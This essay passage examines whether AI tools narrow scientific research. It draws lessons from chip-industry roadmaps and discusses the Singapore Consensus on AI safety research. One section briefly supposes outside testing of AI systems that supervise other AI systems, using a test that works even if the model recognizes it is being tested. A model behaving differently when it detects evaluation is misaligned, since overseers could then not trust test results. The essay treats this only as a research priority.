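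Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, found that 12 leading models from four providers also converged when asked for hypotheses in two natural sciences. They argue that the stage of training that rewards answers people prefer pushes models towards consensus. If they are right, developers could reduce this convergence by training models differently. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that extra training made a small model cover different research approaches more evenly, raising its score from 0.738 to 0.943, where 1 is the most even coverage.

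### Whether AI has narrowed science so far

Similar suggestions don't narrow research unless people act on them. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the study most often cited as evidence of narrowing, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and found 310,957, or 0.75 percent. They then placed papers in a space like Tang and Yang's and compared how widely random batches of AI papers and of other papers were spread.

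The AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often, which suggests that researchers were concentrating on popular results without building on each other's work. Individual scientists had good reason to use AI, since those who did published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't.

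Hao and colleagues conclude that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they compared AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it. Even if AI papers cover a narrower range, they would narrow science as a whole only if AI drew researchers away from other topics. The study found that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, but this could mean that AI is most useful there. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They also left out computer science, and most of the AI in their data was older machine learning that scientists used for analysis, not for choosing topics.

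Two studies of the period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 found little sign that research had narrowed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the technical vocabulary of randomly chosen papers overlapped, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Mathematics and physics stayed as varied as before. Computer science papers became more alike, but they had been doing so at a nearly steady rate since long before 2022. An apparent narrowing in the health and life sciences came largely from standard wording about licences and authors' contributions.

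*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tracks 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. In 2025, 35.5 percent published in a field that was new to them, up from 30.4 percent in 2022, and papers were spread more evenly across topics. AI may not have caused these changes, because the scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI were already more exploratory before 2022.

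The evidence that AI has narrowed science as a whole is therefore weak. But none of these studies covered laboratories using AI to decide which projects to fund, and any effects would take several years to appear in published papers.

### For better: a shared schedule for safety research

Safety research is a better candidate for a roadmap than most AI research, because several of its parts are useful only together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) already lists priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. It also identifies "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors gain from sharing results, as Boeing and Airbus gain from sharing safety information. The document came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025. A committee of eight wrote a draft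 and revised it after several rounds of comments, much as the chip committees had done.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed a second meeting that May. It added a fourth area, on preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Its summary lists the most urgent research in each policy area, but doesn't give dates and quantities as a chip roadmap does. Research teams can learn from it what other experts consider important, but not when the work they depend on will be ready.

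Suppose governments want outsiders to test any AI system that a company uses to supervise other AI systems. This requires three things listed among the 2026 priorities: a test that works even if the model recognizes it, secure access for the outside testers, and clear limits on what the results may show. In this invented timeline, a university group needs 18 months to develop the test, and a public institute needs 12 months to build a secure facility. Companies and governments then need 6 months of trial results to agree on the limits.

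If the institute waits for the test result before it starts building, the project takes 18 + 12 + 6 = 36 months. If it trusts the schedule and builds while the university group is still working, the project takes 18 + 6 = 24 months, a year less, without anyone working faster.

An AI forecast could show where extra money would help most. If the forecast chance of being ready on time is 60 percent for the test and 90 percent each for the facility and the limits, the chance that all three are on time is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49 percent. Paying a second, independent team with the same chance of success to develop the test would raise this to 68 percent, while a second facility would raise it to only 53 percent. The chip committees looked for "showstoppers" in the same way, but they met only a few times a year, and a model could update its estimates every week.

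It is unclear whether current models could make such forecasts well. Researchers have tested systems that predict citations, new combinations of topics or experimental scores, but not whether a safety project will finish on time. The institute would also lose its investment if the test failed, so it might not build early unless a public funder agreed to share the loss. Companies might not use the test once it existed. The 2026 Singapore document points out that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and calls for stronger incentives to use them. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several Chinese institutions attended the first meeting, but they took part as individuals and didn't commit their employers to anything.

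### For worse: a direction that nobody tests

Suppose five laboratories are considering the same 100 research directions, and each can test ten a year. One direction has a 30 percent chance of working, and success would be worth 20 times the cost of the test, so the test is worth six times its cost on average. A model that all five laboratories use wrongly estimates the chance at 3 percent. By that estimate, the test is worth only 0.6 times its cost and is not worth running.

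If the laboratories used their own judgement, and each had a 20 percent chance of testing this direction in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within three years would be

1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 96 percent.

If all five laboratories follow the model, none of them tests the direction it underrates, so no result corrects the score. The model's record on the directions they do test may still look excellent. Retraining could make the error worse if the model learns to treat a lack of papers as a bad sign. The chip industry, by contrast, discovered its mistake about 157-nanometre lithography by working on the technology.

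This could happen in materials science, for example. Bisht and colleagues describe how several groups of battery researchers may each screen the same family of materials and drop it without publishing. A model trained on the published literature can't easily tell such a family from one that nobody has tried. They also cite a 2016 study in which a model that had learned from unpublished failed experiments was better than experienced chemists at predicting how to make new compounds. Failed experiments can be very informative, but laboratories have little reason to share them.

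The model may also be right about most of the directions it rejects, which would save the laboratories a lot of money. And the laboratories would be unlikely to follow it completely. If just one of the five kept using its own judgement, the chance of a test within three years would be 49 percent. One independent laboratory, or a public funder willing to support one, would therefore remove about half of the danger in this example.

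### Safeguards from roadmap practice

The roadmap's colour code separated problems with known solutions from those without. A research forecast would need to separate directions that have failed in tests from directions that nobody has tested. Suppose the shared model rejects 90 of 100 directions, including ten that are untested, and five laboratories each set aside one test a year for rejected directions. If they choose at random from all 90, the chance that at least one of them tests a particular untested direction in a given year is about 5 percent. If they choose at random from the ten untested directions, the chance is 41 percent. If they divide those ten among themselves, they will test them all in two years.

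AI forecasts could coordinate laboratories only if the laboratories report what they have tried. Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository in which researchers would register AI-generated hypotheses before testing them. Researchers could then learn about unpublished failures, but competitors could also see what a laboratory was working on. Commercial laboratories would probably refuse to take part unless they could delay publication of their entries.

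**Listing rival routes.** Roadmaps listed several candidates for the next kind of lithography. This kept the alternatives visible but didn't pay for them, as Intel and the American government did for extreme-ultraviolet lithography. An AI system can go further by giving different people different advice. Xu and colleagues score each suggestion as

fit with the researcher − λ × similarity to the closest suggestion already made to someone else,

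where λ sets how much repetition counts. Suppose λ is 0.2. An idea with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.62, and loses to one with a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.4, which scores 0.67. In a test on 95 AI researchers, this reduced the average similarity between each suggestion and its nearest neighbour from 0.663 to 0.608, while keeping 99.9 percent of the fit.

The method requires one system to record all the suggestions it makes. Its operator would have a great deal of influence over the field, perhaps more than Gargini had over the chip roadmap. But someone has to look at all the suggestions together. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains that every idea can look original on its own while the range of ideas across a community shrinks.

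**Open authorship.** The Singapore documents name their contributors, so readers can consider whose interests the priorities might serve. A model's forecast has no such list of contributors, but the developer could publish the model's training data and the definition of success it uses, and state whether the developer competes with the laboratories that use the model. This would help readers spot a biased forecast, but it wouldn't help with the neglected direction, because the model rejected that through error rather than bias.

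Forecasters could store each forecast, then score and revise it on a date set in advance, because an AI company may replace its model before anyone has compared the old one's forecasts with the results. But the chip committee revised its forecasts regularly and still took three or four years to correct the one for clock speeds, even though the evidence was public. There would be no evidence about a research direction that nobody had tested, so each new edition would repeat the same low score. Fixed revision dates are therefore useful only if laboratories also set aside some tests for directions the model rejects.

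### What antitrust law would allow

Flamm notes that the American law that protected the chip roadmaps covers research consortia that register. Such a law would probably cover a joint project to develop a safety test, because the project would add research and leave the companies free to compete on their products.

Dividing up the ten untested directions is more awkward, because each laboratory would agree to leave some research to its competitors. The arrangement would be easier to defend if every laboratory could still test any direction, or if a public funder assigned the work. An agreement to abandon a direction would be much harder to justify. Agreements to slow AI development raise similar problems, which is partly why Amodei wants governments involved.

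Antitrust law deals mainly with agreements, and laboratories that separately ask the same AI model for advice haven't agreed to anything. They could reduce the variety of research as much as a cartel would, probably without breaking the law. This might become illegal if the model's provider passed one laboratory's confidential plans to another, or if the laboratories had an understanding that they would all follow the model's advice. The simplest remedy might be for the laboratories to meet, compare the directions they had all rejected, and check whether anyone had tested them.
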